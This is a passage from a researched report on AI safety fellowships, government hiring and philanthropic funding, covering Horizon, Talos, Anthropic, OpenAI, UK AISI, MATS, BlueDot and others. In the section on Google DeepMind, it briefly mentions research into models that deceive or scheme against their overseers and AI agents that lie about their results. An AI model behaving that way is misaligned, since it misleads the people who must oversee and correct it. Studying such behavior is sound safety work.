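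The hosts also have power, since they can turn a fellow down and they assign the work. Zwetsloot gave the example of fellows who worked on auditing AI tools for equity, which addresses one of the present-day harms that critics thought the network neglected.

The criticism continued in 2025, now focusing mainly on controls on exporting advanced chips to China, which many effective altruists support. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* identified two fellows who, according to their profiles on Horizon's website, had worked on these controls. One had supported the controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the other had researched them at the federal bureau that administers them. Both received offers to continue working in government.

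The article's larger claim, about legislation, has much weaker support. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones when buying advanced chips. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with it. The fellow may have contributed to the bill, but Banks could also have supported it without any help, since concern about China's military is common among national security conservatives. An office that already works on chips also has good reason to want a fellow who understands them. Proving influence would require drafts, emails or testimony about what the fellow did.

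The article also links Horizon to effective altruism through its leaders' former jobs. Zwetsloot and Horizon's senior director for programs had both worked at CSET, whose founder, Jason Matheny, had been called a "luminary" of the movement. Having worked for someone with that reputation is weak evidence of a person's own beliefs. Matheny's former seat on Horizon's advisory board is a more direct connection, and the early funding is stronger evidence than either.

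Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that the AI industry placing its staff in Congress is a conflict of interest. Horizon says it accepts no corporate money, so any conflict would come from a foundation's interests and from fellows' former employers. Horizon told the Examiner that its donors and fellows "span the ideological spectrum". It had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. That split makes a partisan motive unlikely, but a funder that cared about AI risk would also want to reach both parties.

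### Talos

The Talos Fellowship began as the EU Tech Policy Fellowship, run by Training for Good, an effective altruist training organisation. Training for Good's *Announcing the EU Tech Policy Fellowship*, posted on the EA Forum, was aimed mainly at new graduates in policy or technology. It argued that experience and contacts early in a career would bring influence later. Some fellows were to receive a month's stipend while they applied for jobs, along with interview practice and feedback on their CVs.

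The movement also provided early funding. Longterm Wiki's *8-month programme helping ambitious graduates to launch EU policy careers* records a 2022 grant from the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects that build the effective altruist community. Another grant that year was for about ten trainees.

Training for Good's *Apply now for the EU Tech Policy Fellowship 2023* invited EU citizens to apply for the fellowship's second round, which focused mainly on AI. The round combined a six-week study group with two intensive weeks in Brussels.

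Training for Good later became the Talos Network and renamed the fellowship. In *Talos Network needs your support in 2025*, Conrad described a program in which fellows complete eight weeks of training on EU AI policy, spend seven days meeting policymakers in Brussels, and then take a placement of four to six months. Conrad's appeal on the funding site Manifund raised nothing, but Talos has since found other donors and still takes about 50 people a year.

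Applicants should normally have finished a first degree before the training week, and many fellows have a master's. In a call for applications on the EA Forum, the organisers expressed particular interest in people with a background in machine learning or public policy. Mason-Williams (2025), in *My Experience as a Talos Fellow*, recalls being one of 20 people chosen from "thousands of applicants" for that spring's cohort, which would be an acceptance rate of 1% or less.

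The organisations that host Talos fellows have varied interests. A Talos fundraising post on the EA Forum lists the Centre for European Policy Studies, an established Brussels think tank, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which works on civil liberties. It also lists the Open Markets Institute, a critic of corporate monopolies, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Future of Life Institute's *Talos Network* (2026) records a grant to the fellowship, so the institute has both hosted fellows and helped pay for the program. Unlike Horizon's placements in Congress, these placements are mostly at organisations that try to influence lawmakers from outside.

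### Where policy fellows come from

According to their published biographies, some recent fellows have ordinary professional backgrounds. Centre for Future Generations' *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows* introduces one fellow trained in economics and public policy and another trained in machine learning. Mason-Williams took part in Talos while studying for a doctorate. Brian O'Neil joined Horizon after a master's degree in biological threats, according to Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O'Neil ('25) Enters the Policy World*. A former GovAI fellow listed in IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* had built neural networks for brain-computer interfaces at NASA and then worked for the Foreign Office.

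Universities and employers chose to publicise most of these five people, so the group is not a representative sample and can't be used to estimate a percentage for any of the programs. Their jobs and degrees also don't show whether they belonged to an effective altruist group. Even a full set of biographies would probably miss some members, because people such as Ryan Kidd of MATS leave out their involvement. Researchers could get a useful count by recording the last job or degree of every fellow in a cohort and separately asking whether they had been involved in the movement before applying.

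A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that its fellows held a wide range of views on effective altruism, and that some were sceptical of it. Some fellows have published essays against the movement's more apocalyptic arguments about AI. Fellows therefore need not agree with the movement, although they could still have learned about the fellowship through it.

Horizon advertises both inside and outside the effective altruism movement. It advertised its 2026 cohort on the EA Forum, and its call for 2027 appeared on careers pages at Binghamton and Rutgers universities. Zwetsloot has also described campus talks, a workshop with Brown University's Pandemic Center and webinars with a school at Texas A&M.

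GovAI's 18,000 applications are the best evidence that interest in these programs now extends well beyond effective altruism. If all of the roughly 7,400 active members in 80,000 Hours' 2021 estimate had applied to GovAI once in 2025, they would have submitted only about 41% of the applications. The movement may have grown since 2021, and some people may have applied for more than one round, but it is very unlikely that all its members applied. The comparison doesn't show whether the people GovAI accepted came from outside the movement, because several thousand members could easily have filled all 81 places.

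## Fellowships run by AI companies and governments

Horizon uses donated money to place people in government. AI companies and governments have also begun to recruit newcomers to AI safety directly, mostly with their own money. In several cases, people from the older nonprofit programs help choose or teach these recruits.

### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, set a deadline of 20 January 2025 for applications to a pilot fellowship with 10 to 15 fellows. Its researchers had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year, and several of its employees had started out as such collaborators. The company thought many talented engineers and researchers were interested in AI safety but did not know how to move into it. It mainly had mid-career technical professionals in mind.

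The pilot paid fellows $2,100 a week for six months, according to a version of Anthropic's announcement on LessWrong. Fellows were not employees and did not work in Anthropic's offices. They used publicly available models, met their mentors weekly, and could work from shared offices in the Bay Area or London alongside other AI safety researchers. Anthropic wanted each fellow to finish the program with a paper as first or joint first author.

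The program has grown quickly. Anthropic reports that more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025. It now lasts four months, and Anthropic raised the stipend to $3,850 a week for the cohorts starting in May and July 2026. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) repeats an estimate from LessWrong that the company accepted about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applications. That would be just over 30 people, at a much lower acceptance rate than the roughly 5% at MATS in summer 2026.

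More than 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined Anthropic to work on safety full time. The fellowship is therefore partly a long job trial, as MLAB was for Redwood. In the 2026 job description, Anthropic asked for people interested in a permanent role.

Anthropic has changed the publication figures it gives for its fellowship. In the description for May and July 2026, it wrote that over 80% of fellows in "our previous cohorts" had produced papers. A version for July 2026 and later attributes the same 80% to "one of our earlier cohorts", so the figure is not a reliable guide to the program's usual rate. Anthropic now reports that over 65% of all fellows have published work from the fellowship. Results have not necessarily got worse, because recent fellows may not have finished and a fellow can produce a paper without publishing it.

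Anthropic pays for the program and its researchers propose the projects, but it has left much of the administration to Constellation. For the mid-2026 cohorts, Constellation managed applications and interviews and ran the Berkeley workspace. Some mentors also come from the older programs. Evan Hubinger, the only mentor in the 2021 MATS trial, was on Anthropic's first list of mentors.

None of the published criteria favours people who have been through MATS, ARENA or BlueDot. In its first call, Anthropic said it was "just as interested" in people new to the field, provided they had exceptional technical ability and real commitment. It now says applicants need no doctorate, publications or previous machine learning experience, and that fellows have come from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. Earlier training could still help in practice. The 2026 description listed experience in the program's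 research areas as an advantage, and someone who had spent three months on interpretability at MATS would have it. Anthropic also checked references, and a MATS mentor could provide a good one. The company has not reported how many fellows had done another program first.

Applicants for those cohorts also had to be "motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems". MATS and Astra use almost the same words. So the program kept the older fellowships' purpose, even though a company funded it.

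Both the effective altruism opportunities board and university offices advertise Anthropic's fellowship. The board's listing, *AI Safety Fellow*, presents it partly as a way to learn about important cause areas. UChicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* presents it to graduate students as an ordinary award and doesn't mention effective altruism.

### Anthropic's programs for other experts

According to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a notice from an engineering school's careers office, the fellowship had five tracks by September 2026: AI safety, AI security, machine learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. Fellows who make training run faster or improve reinforcement learning may be doing work that has little to do with safety, so the total number of Anthropic fellows will become a less useful measure of how many people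 enter AI safety.

The newer tracks may also rely less on Constellation. Anthropic offered economics and policy fellows starting in January 2027 a shared workspace in San Francisco instead of Berkeley, and took their applications through its own form. The stipend was $4,615 a week, equivalent to about $240,000 a year.

A separate fellowship has weaker ties to the older programs. Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* describes a four-month post paying $100,000 to $167,000, for people with a doctorate or equivalent research experience in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy or law. Fellows test how well Claude reasons about hard questions in their field and build exercises that Anthropic can use to evaluate or train it. They must be excited about AI's potential to reason well, but the minimum qualifications do not include concern about catastrophic risk. In *Conceptual Research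 Fellowships at Anthropic*, Crawford (2026) shared the call with readers of a blog for law professors, so a legal scholar could learn of it without going through an effective altruist group, website or course.

In November 2026 Anthropic also opened a residency for professors in quantitative subjects, technical founders and senior engineers who want to move into AI safety. It lasts six weeks to six months and pays at an annual rate of $350,000 to $500,000. Residents need no background in machine learning and get time to study it. Hubinger is again among the possible mentors. Anthropic argues that as AI models improve, the scarce skill in research is judging which problems are worth working on, and that senior people in other fields already have this skill. MATS and BlueDot built their programs mostly for people earlier in their careers.

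### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot Safety Fellowship on 6 April, to run from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows have OpenAI mentors and must produce something substantial, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. They receive credits for using OpenAI's models but cannot use its internal systems.

OpenAI's terms closely resembled Anthropic's. The Particle.news article *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship for Independent AI Risk Research* reports the same stipend of $3,850 a week, and about $15,000 a month for computing. Fellows can work at Constellation in Berkeley, and OpenAI gave applicants a Constellation email address for questions. The table converts weekly stipends into monthly ones.

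| Fellowship | Length | Monthly stipend | Monthly research or computing budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first cohort (2025) | 6 months | about $9,100 | about $10,000 |
| Anthropic, May and July 2026 | 4 months | about $16,700 | about $15,000 |
| OpenAI, 2026–27 | nearly 5 months | about $16,700 | about $15,000 |
| Astra | 5 months | $8,400 | about $15,000 |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000, plus housing, meals and travel | $8,000 |

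The MATS figures come from *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*. Free housing in Berkeley closes part of the pay gap, but the companies still pay enough to attract engineers who could not support a family on a MATS stipend. They may also draw strong applicants away from the nonprofits, since someone with offers from both a company and MATS would give up more than $11,000 a month in cash by choosing MATS.

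OpenAI's fellowship resembles the older programs less in its selection criteria than in its administration. It welcomed people from social science, privacy and human-computer interaction, and said it valued research ability, technical judgement and execution most. Its priorities included ethics, privacy, robustness, the oversight of AI agents, and severe misuse. A researcher on algorithmic bias might have done badly on MATS's risk ranking but could have made a good case to OpenAI. The effective altruism opportunities board also listed the fellowship, in *Safety Fellowship*, so the movement's members were among those who heard of it.

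The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* reports that the announcement appeared on social media hours after *The New Yorker* published an investigation of the company. The magazine reported that OpenAI had dissolved two safety teams and no longer listed safety among its most significant activities in its tax filings. The publicity may have influenced the timing of the announcement, but OpenAI would have needed more than a few hours to arrange mentors and an office with an outside organisation. A critic could reasonably ask whether outside fellows without internal access can replace employees who had it.

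Google DeepMind does not appear to run its own safety fellowship, but its researchers teach at MATS, which is therefore the main organised way to learn from DeepMind's safety team without already working there. MATS's *Google DeepMind* describes a London stream whose mentors include Victoria Krakovna, who studies whether models deceive or scheme against the people overseeing them. Possible projects include investigating why AI agents lie about their results and testing how different kinds of training affect whether people can follow a model's written reasoning.

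The academic fellowships DeepMind funds have purposes other than AI safety training. The Wellcome Sanger Institute hosts one in AI and genomics, and says DeepMind does not direct the fellows' research.

### Jobs at the UK AI Security Institute

The British government launched what is now the UK AI Security Institute in 2023 to bring technical knowledge of AI into government. It mostly hires people into jobs instead of training them in cohorts. According to UK AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, technical applicants send a CV and a short statement, then complete one or two skills tests and two to four interviews. The process is similar to applying for a fellowship, but successful applicants get a salary, a pension and, in some teams, early access to AI models that companies have not released.

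British civil servants normally get their jobs on merit through "fair and open competition", and UK AISI promised to follow this rule in its 2025 advertisement *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*. Nonprofits are not bound by the rule, so MATS could fill its first round by recommendation alone, which a civil service panel normally could not do.

The institute has not always hired through open competition. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that in 2024 the institute wanted to hire people who were used to starting work about a week after applying. The commission, which regulates civil service hiring, can legally make exceptions where the needs of the service justify them. It piloted a new approach called "Class Approvals", which let the institute hire a small number of people without open competition,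 within set limits on the types of role and how it assessed candidates. Candidates had to go through technical and behavioural interviews. The commission monitored the results, expanded the pilot, and has since offered the approach to other organisations.

UK AISI advertised one of these less usual jobs in 2024. It labelled the post "Temporary (not fair and open)" and offered a loan or secondment of 12 to 24 months. The salary was £85,000 to £135,000, about half of it an allowance on top of normal civil service pay. Despite the label, the institute advertised the post publicly, so applicants did not need to know anyone there.

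Personal contacts can matter more when exceptions are used, because a manager in a hurry will think first of people whose work they know. There is no evidence that the institute used exceptions to favour effective altruists. The commission requires the institute to publish exceptions for senior posts, but a list of appointments cannot show how managers found each person.

Government hiring also has restrictions that fellowships do not. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, but other staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules. Some posts need security clearance, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK, or ten for the highest level. An American who had lived in the UK only for a summer fellowship in London would usually not qualify for those posts.

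Alumni of the nonprofit programs have nevertheless found jobs there. MATS's *UKAISI Red-Team* lists two of the institute's researchers as MATS mentors. Giorgi Giglemiani had previously done research at LASR Labs. Asa Cooper Stickland mentored for MATS, SPAR and Pivotal after doing MATS under the researcher Owain Evans, who has also helped to mentor a project in Anthropic's fellowship. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* also names the institute and Google DeepMind among its alumni's employers. Such lists leave out everyone who joined by another route, so they don't show what share of the institute's more than 100 technical hires came through the programs. Those hires include senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford.

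The institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), offers a more conventional secondment, which brings mid- and late-career experts into its policy teams part-time for 12 months. The scheme covers science and technology generally, and is more useful to an established specialist than to someone hoping to start a career in AI safety.

### Public grants for alignment research

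Governments also support newcomers indirectly by funding research. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a fund that awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The average grant was about £450,000, enough to employ several researchers for a year or more. The institute can also give projects computing power and advice from its alignment team.

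The fund's backers include public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia, philanthropic and investment funds, and the companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Coefficient Giving is not listed as a backer. The institute did not expect to run a similar round in 2026.

UK AISI's *Grants* describes an earlier scheme, the Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 with grants of up to £200,000 for researchers at universities and nonprofits. Applicants first submitted an expression of interest, and those shortlisted then developed a full proposal with a member of the institute's staff. The institute normally paid monthly in arrears, after recipients had reported on their progress. Graduates without savings, unlike universities, often can't wait that long for money. Someone new to the field would probably benefit only if the head of a funded team chose them to join it,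 perhaps as a doctoral student or research assistant.

Public grants are quite different from the Long-Term Future Fund's grants to individuals. They support universities and nonprofits that can employ newcomers, and leave those institutions to recruit in their own ways. A grant to a computer science department would bring in people with no link to effective altruism far more often than a grant to an AI safety nonprofit would.

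### Separate routes, or a later stage of the same one

Some of the company and government programs appear to have origins separate from effective altruism. No effective altruist group founded them, and a company with thousands of job applicants or a government with the power to tax could keep recruiting without the movement's money. Careers offices and professional blogs advertise some of the fellowships to people who may never have read the EA Forum. Anthropic's program for philosophers and lawyers has different aims from MATS, and the British institute works under rules set by Parliament and an independent commission.

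The other view is that companies and governments have added a better-paid stage to a route that already existed. They had little need to invent a training method, because MATS already offered mentored research with a stipend and a paper at the end. Anthropic and OpenAI both chose Constellation to host fellows. Researchers also move back and forth between programs as fellows, mentors and employees. MATS now offers its own residency of 6 to 24 months, with salaries of $155,000 to $285,000. According to cleverhack, its advisers come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the British institute and its American counterpart.

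The second view better fits the safety fellowships at Anthropic and OpenAI, at least as they worked in mid-2026. An applicant could come to either one from a university, but Constellation would still provide the Berkeley office, and many of the people working there would have come from Astra or another safety program. The first view better fits Anthropic's fellowship for philosophers and lawyers. The British institute is an independent employer that hires from the older programs and elsewhere, and its grants mostly support people who already have an academic post.

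The mentors' backgrounds are fairly weak evidence that these fellowships have effective altruist origins. The field was small until recently, so almost anyone with enough experience to teach in 2026 had worked with people from MATS, Redwood or MIRI. Even a company that wanted nothing to do with effective altruism would have had trouble finding senior alignment researchers without such connections. The choice of Constellation is better evidence, because Anthropic and OpenAI both have large recruitment departments and could have handled a few thousand applications themselves.

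Constellation has managed applications for Anthropic and for its own Astra Fellowship, so it could help resolve the dispute by publishing how many applicants and successful candidates had previously taken part in BlueDot, ARENA or MATS. Outsiders could then compare the acceptance rates of alumni and other applicants. A higher rate for alumni would not prove favouritism, because the programs teach relevant skills and select able people. But if only a tenth of the successful applicants were alumni, it would be hard to describe the company fellowships as the next stage after those programs.

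### Doctorates and ordinary internships

The nonprofit programs had the least influence on doctoral study and ordinary machine learning internships. The University of Cambridge ran eight-week paid research placements in AI in summer 2026, with money from Google DeepMind and others. Each student worked with a researcher in the computer science department and had a doctoral student as a mentor. The placements closely resembled a small fellowship, but a university department designed them, and the projects could be about any part of AI.

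Someone could go from such a placement to a doctorate, spend a few years as an engineer, and then apply directly to DeepMind's safety team, without needing contact with an effective altruist organisation at any step. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) required a degree or equivalent practical experience, three years of work in software or machine learning, and experience with research teams. It listed safety research only as a preferred qualification.

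Academic careers and the older programs often overlap. Stickland earned a doctorate at Edinburgh, did postdoctoral research at New York University and took part in MATS. Sam Bowman, who supervised the postdoctoral research, is now a possible mentor for Anthropic's fellows. An ordinary internship can also begin with an introduction from 80,000 Hours, as Zac Kenton's did, so a CV that lists only universities and companies may leave out the introduction that connected them.

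## Who pays for the programs

AI companies and governments mostly pay for their own programs. The nonprofit programs rely on donors, and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest. It publishes many of its grants, so anyone can add up much of what it has given a program. The totals are easy to get wrong because a lot of the money passed through other organisations and some amounts changed after publication.

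### MATS, grant by grant

Before MATS became a separate charity, Open Philanthropy funded it through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), AI Safety Support and, for activities in London, Conjecture. Seven grants for the first four cohorts add up as follows:

$195,000 + $1,008,127 + $1,538,000 + $2,047,268 + $245,000 + $1,240,840 + $428,942 = $6,703,177

This total is too low because it omits a grant. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* (2023), the page for the $245,000 grant, refers to previous support from October 2022, but none of the seven grants dates from that month. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London* (2022) records the missing grant of $457,380, which brings the total to $7,160,557.

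Someone who looked only at grants to BERI would find 51% of this money. AI Safety Support received 39% and Conjecture 10%.

The grants grew with MATS. In 2024 the funder paid for two cohorts at once through two grants, one recorded in Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) and the other made to the new MATS charity, MATS Research. Later that year it also paid for an extension, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension*, and for research costs, according to Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses* (2024).

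| Date | Purpose | Paid to | Amount | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Cohort 1 | BERI | $195,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| April 2022 | Cohort 2 | BERI | $1,008,127 | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2022 | London program | Conjecture | $457,380 | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2022 | Cohort 3 | BERI | $2,047,268 | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2022 | Cohort 3 | AI Safety Support | $1,538,000 | Open Philanthropy |
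| April 2023 | Cohort 3, London extension | Conjecture | $245,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| June 2023 | Cohort 4 | AI Safety Support | $1,240,840 | Open Philanthropy |
| June 2023 | Cohort 4 | BERI | $428,942 | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2023 | MATS program | BERI | $2,641,368 | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2023 | Winter 2023-24 | AI Safety Support | $732,631 | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2024 | Cohorts 6 and 7 | AI Safety Support | $2,381,609 | Open Philanthropy |
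| 2024 | Cohorts 6 and 7 | MATS Research | $3,382,029 | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2024 | Extension | AI Safety Support | $709,567 | Longterm Wiki |
| December 2024 | Research costs | MATS Research | $660,000 | Good Ventures |

The 14 entries total $17,667,761. If both grants from November 2023 were for the winter cohort, Open Philanthropy spent about $54,000 on each of the cohort's 63 fellows.

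Calculating these amounts as a share of MATS's income also requires knowing what other donors gave. Impala's *MATS RESEARCH INC*, a summary of the charity's 2024 tax filing, puts its revenue at $6.3 million. It lists grants from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, BERI and Founders Pledge. Open Philanthropy is not listed, although it had recommended about $4 million for the charity that year. This is probably because the Silicon Valley foundation manages donor-advised funds, accounts whose owners recommend gifts, so a tax filing may name the foundation instead of the donor.

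The amounts support this explanation. The largest grant in the filing exceeded $4 million, and Open Philanthropy's two 2024 awards to MATS Research total $4,042,029. If that grant combines the two awards, Open Philanthropy provided about 64% of the charity's $6.3 million revenue. Either way, the grant was more than half of the revenue, contrary to the claim in Impala's automatically written overview that no funder provided half.

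Another $3.1 million went to AI Safety Support for MATS in 2024. If none of it later moved to the new charity, the funder's share for the whole program was about 76%.

MATS has also received support from OpenAI, whose models its fellows study. In March 2026, OpenAI donated access to ChatGPT Pro and the coding tool Codex, according to MATS's *Financial Transparency*, a list of donations since it became a separate charity. The estimated value was $120,000, less than 1% of what Open Philanthropy had given MATS by the end of 2024.

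### ARENA's revised grants

ARENA started with much less, an $18,800 grant from Open Philanthropy in February 2023. Two larger grants followed that May. Open Philanthropy gave Conjecture $223,569 to host the program, and AI Safety Support received $146,165 (Good Ventures, *AI Safety Support — AI Safety Technical Program*, 2023).

The amount of the next grant, from November 2023, is uncertain. Open Philanthropy first published it as £100,000, or $127,350. A later copy of the funder's records, Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2023)* (2026), gives £80,268, or $98,186. Open Philanthropy probably reduced the grant after announcing it, as it did with a grant to BlueDot.

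Open Philanthropy then gave £245,895 (about $318,272) in July 2024. In January 2025 it announced a further £817,200, which it raised to £845,790 (about $1,037,061) that May, according to Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)* (2025).

The six entries total $1,842,053 with the lower figure for November 2023 and $1,871,217 with the higher one. The 2025 grant makes up more than half of the lower total. Either way, ARENA received about a tenth as much as MATS, which is unsurprising for a five-week bootcamp that pays no stipend.

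### BlueDot's $71 million

BlueDot Impact says it has raised $71 million. It gives yearly amounts only for 2024 ($5 million) and 2025 ($25 million), and does not name the donors on the same page.

Both amounts closely match grants from Open Philanthropy. In August 2024 it awarded BlueDot £3,867,018 (about $4,977,548) over two years, according to Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)* (2024). In June 2025 it awarded another $25,649,888 over three years, according to Good Ventures. BlueDot therefore appears to have raised almost all its money in those two years from one funder.

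The first of these grants later shrank by half. Good Ventures' *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)* (2024) gives the amount as $2,468,511 and notes a change in February 2025. Neither organisation explained the change, but the three-year grant came four months later, so the funder may have replaced the second year of the old grant with the first year of the new one.

Open Philanthropy also gave £300,000 (about $388,890) in June 2023, and Good Ventures lists a grant of £1,220,321 (about $1,542,364) for that July. With the reduced figure for 2024, the four grants total $30,049,653, or about 42% of $71 million. The total excludes a grant from June 2022, shortly before the founders launched BlueDot, so the funder's true share is a little higher.

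The donors of the other $41 million or so are harder to identify. BlueDot still reported a total of $35 million some time after the 2025 grant, so about $36 million of the $71 million must have arrived later. Coefficient Giving is the obvious candidate because it has been making much larger grants in 2026, but some of the money could equally have come from private donors. Coefficient's share of the $71 million is therefore between 42% and nearly all.

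Because BlueDot makes grants of its own, someone changing careers on one may be living on Coefficient's money without having applied to Coefficient.

### Kairos and SPAR

SPAR, which began without a grant, now belongs to Kairos. In 2026 Kairos announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving to fund it for two years, and called the grant one of the funder's largest commitments to bringing people into AI safety.

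Kairos has grown to 12 employees and plans to use the money to hire more staff for SPAR and the student groups, run more workshops and start an incubator for new organisations in early 2027. Part of the money goes to university groups. A student organiser who once received a grant from Open Philanthropy might now receive one from Kairos, but the original source would be the same.

SPAR came to depend more on effective altruist money as it grew, whereas programs are usually said to start with that money and gradually become independent. Its first round cost little because the organisers were students and the mentors already had jobs. A program with hundreds of participants needs full-time staff, and Coefficient was willing to pay for them.

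Smaller programs have the same funder. LASR Labs, for example, received £230,010, or about $288,732, according to Open Philanthropy's *LASR Labs Fellowship Program*.

### Other donors, old and new

The Long-Term Future Fund supported some MATS fellows individually, so a search for "MATS" would miss part of its contribution. EA Funds, the effective altruist body that ran the fund, counts more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million. The average grant was about $43,000, enough to support one researcher for some months but not to run a fellowship. Open Philanthropy's grants for MATS alone came to half the fund's total.

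The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) decided in August 2026 to close it. The fund's outgoing head writes in *Closing the LTFF* that the managers had other work they considered more valuable, and that grants to individuals and companies created legal difficulties for the Centre for Effective Altruism. A new Transformative AI Fund will make similar grants, typically below $150,000. It is also part of EA Funds, so effective altruists will still run one of the main sources of small grants.

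The Survival and Flourishing Fund recruits temporary evaluators to rank projects, and donors then choose whose rankings to follow. Manifund publishes proposals and lets individual donors decide which to fund, usually with small amounts. Manifund made 234 grants in 2025, averaging about $26,000.

*AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest for people seeking funding, compares these donors with the newer ones. Its figures cover all AI safety work, not just training, and many are estimates.

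| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20 million |
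| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $4 million |

On these figures, Coefficient provided about 74% of the money in 2025 and will provide about 56% in 2026, even though it is giving far more. Counting two other small funds would barely change either percentage. Much of the expected drop in its share is due to Longview, which advises wealthy donors, and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI. But the foundation's priorities in this area are biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people, so fellowships may get little of its money.

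The newer funds also overlap with the older ones. Lightcone Commons, which uses the Survival and Flourishing Fund's method, expects to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round. Its donors include Jaan Tallinn, who also funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor.

### The largest funder of each program

The table lists Open Philanthropy's grants under the organization's current name, Coefficient Giving. The amounts cover different periods, so they can't be used to rank the programs by cost.

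| Program | Largest known funder | Known amount | Known share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Coefficient Giving | $17.7 million, 2021–24 | Probably about 64% of the charity's 2024 revenue |
| BlueDot Impact | Coefficient Giving | $30 million, 2023–25 | At least 42% of the $71 million raised |
| ARENA | Coefficient Giving | $1.8 million, 2023–25 | Unknown |
| Kairos, including SPAR | Coefficient Giving | $50 million over two years from 2026 | Unknown, probably most |
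| LASR Labs | Coefficient Giving | $289,000 in one grant | Unknown |
| ERA | Coefficient Giving | £661,720 in one grant | Unknown |
| Horizon | Coefficient Giving | Almost $3 million for the 2022 class | Unknown after 2022 |
| Talos | Unclear | Grants from the EA Infrastructure Fund and the Future of Life Institute | Unknown |
| Anthropic and OpenAI fellowships | The companies themselves | Undisclosed | Probably nearly all |

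Funders publish what they give, but calculating their share of a program's income also requires the program's total income, which is much harder to find.

### Money that does not appear in grant records

Private donors don't have to announce their gifts. Longview moves most of its money by recommending grants to philanthropists, so outsiders can't learn from its totals who paid for a particular fellowship. *AI safety funder bulletin* counted only Coefficient's public grants for 2025 and gave no estimate for the grants Coefficient keeps private. EA Funds says it will leave some grants out of its public database when the work requires privacy, but will include them in its totals.

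New grants can take time to become known, even within the field. A reader commenting on the 2026 recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* listed MATS among five organisations that could each use another $10 million. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that such an organisation might already have received "a huge CG grant" that people had not heard about. Another reader said Coefficient had funded almost all of the five, most within the past year.

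Money that passes through fiscal sponsors and intermediaries can be counted twice. If Coefficient gives money to BlueDot and BlueDot gives some of it to a researcher, adding up both organisations' grants counts that part twice. A Coefficient grant also need not be Moskovitz and Tuna's money, since Coefficient raised over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

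### From "AI risk" to "capacity building"

Open Philanthropy moved many of its training grants from one heading to another. It filed its grants for the first three MATS cohorts under risks from advanced AI. For the fourth cohort, it filed BERI's $428,942 grant under that heading but filed AI Safety Support's $1,240,840 grant under a heading about growing the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks. Someone who searched only the AI heading would have found 26% of the money for the fourth cohort.

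Open Philanthropy renamed its community heading "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building" and moved some older grants there. Its description of a November 2023 grant for MATS still places the grant under AI risk, but a later page lists it under capacity building. Open Philanthropy also moved the $3,382,029 for MATS Research, which its database lists under capacity building. ARENA's grants had moved to the new heading by July 2024.

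The new heading had closer historical ties to effective altruism than the old one. Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building* says that its team used to be called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)" and that it mainly supports people who might become "helpful partners, critics, and grantees". A reader could conclude that MATS and ARENA had moved closer to the movement.

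A more likely explanation is that the foundation divided the work between two teams. A fellowship trains people and produces research, so either team could reasonably have paid for it. The December 2024 grant for MATS fellows' research costs stayed under AI risk, which would make sense if one team was paying for training and the other for research. The funder's descriptions of MATS hardly changed in the meantime.

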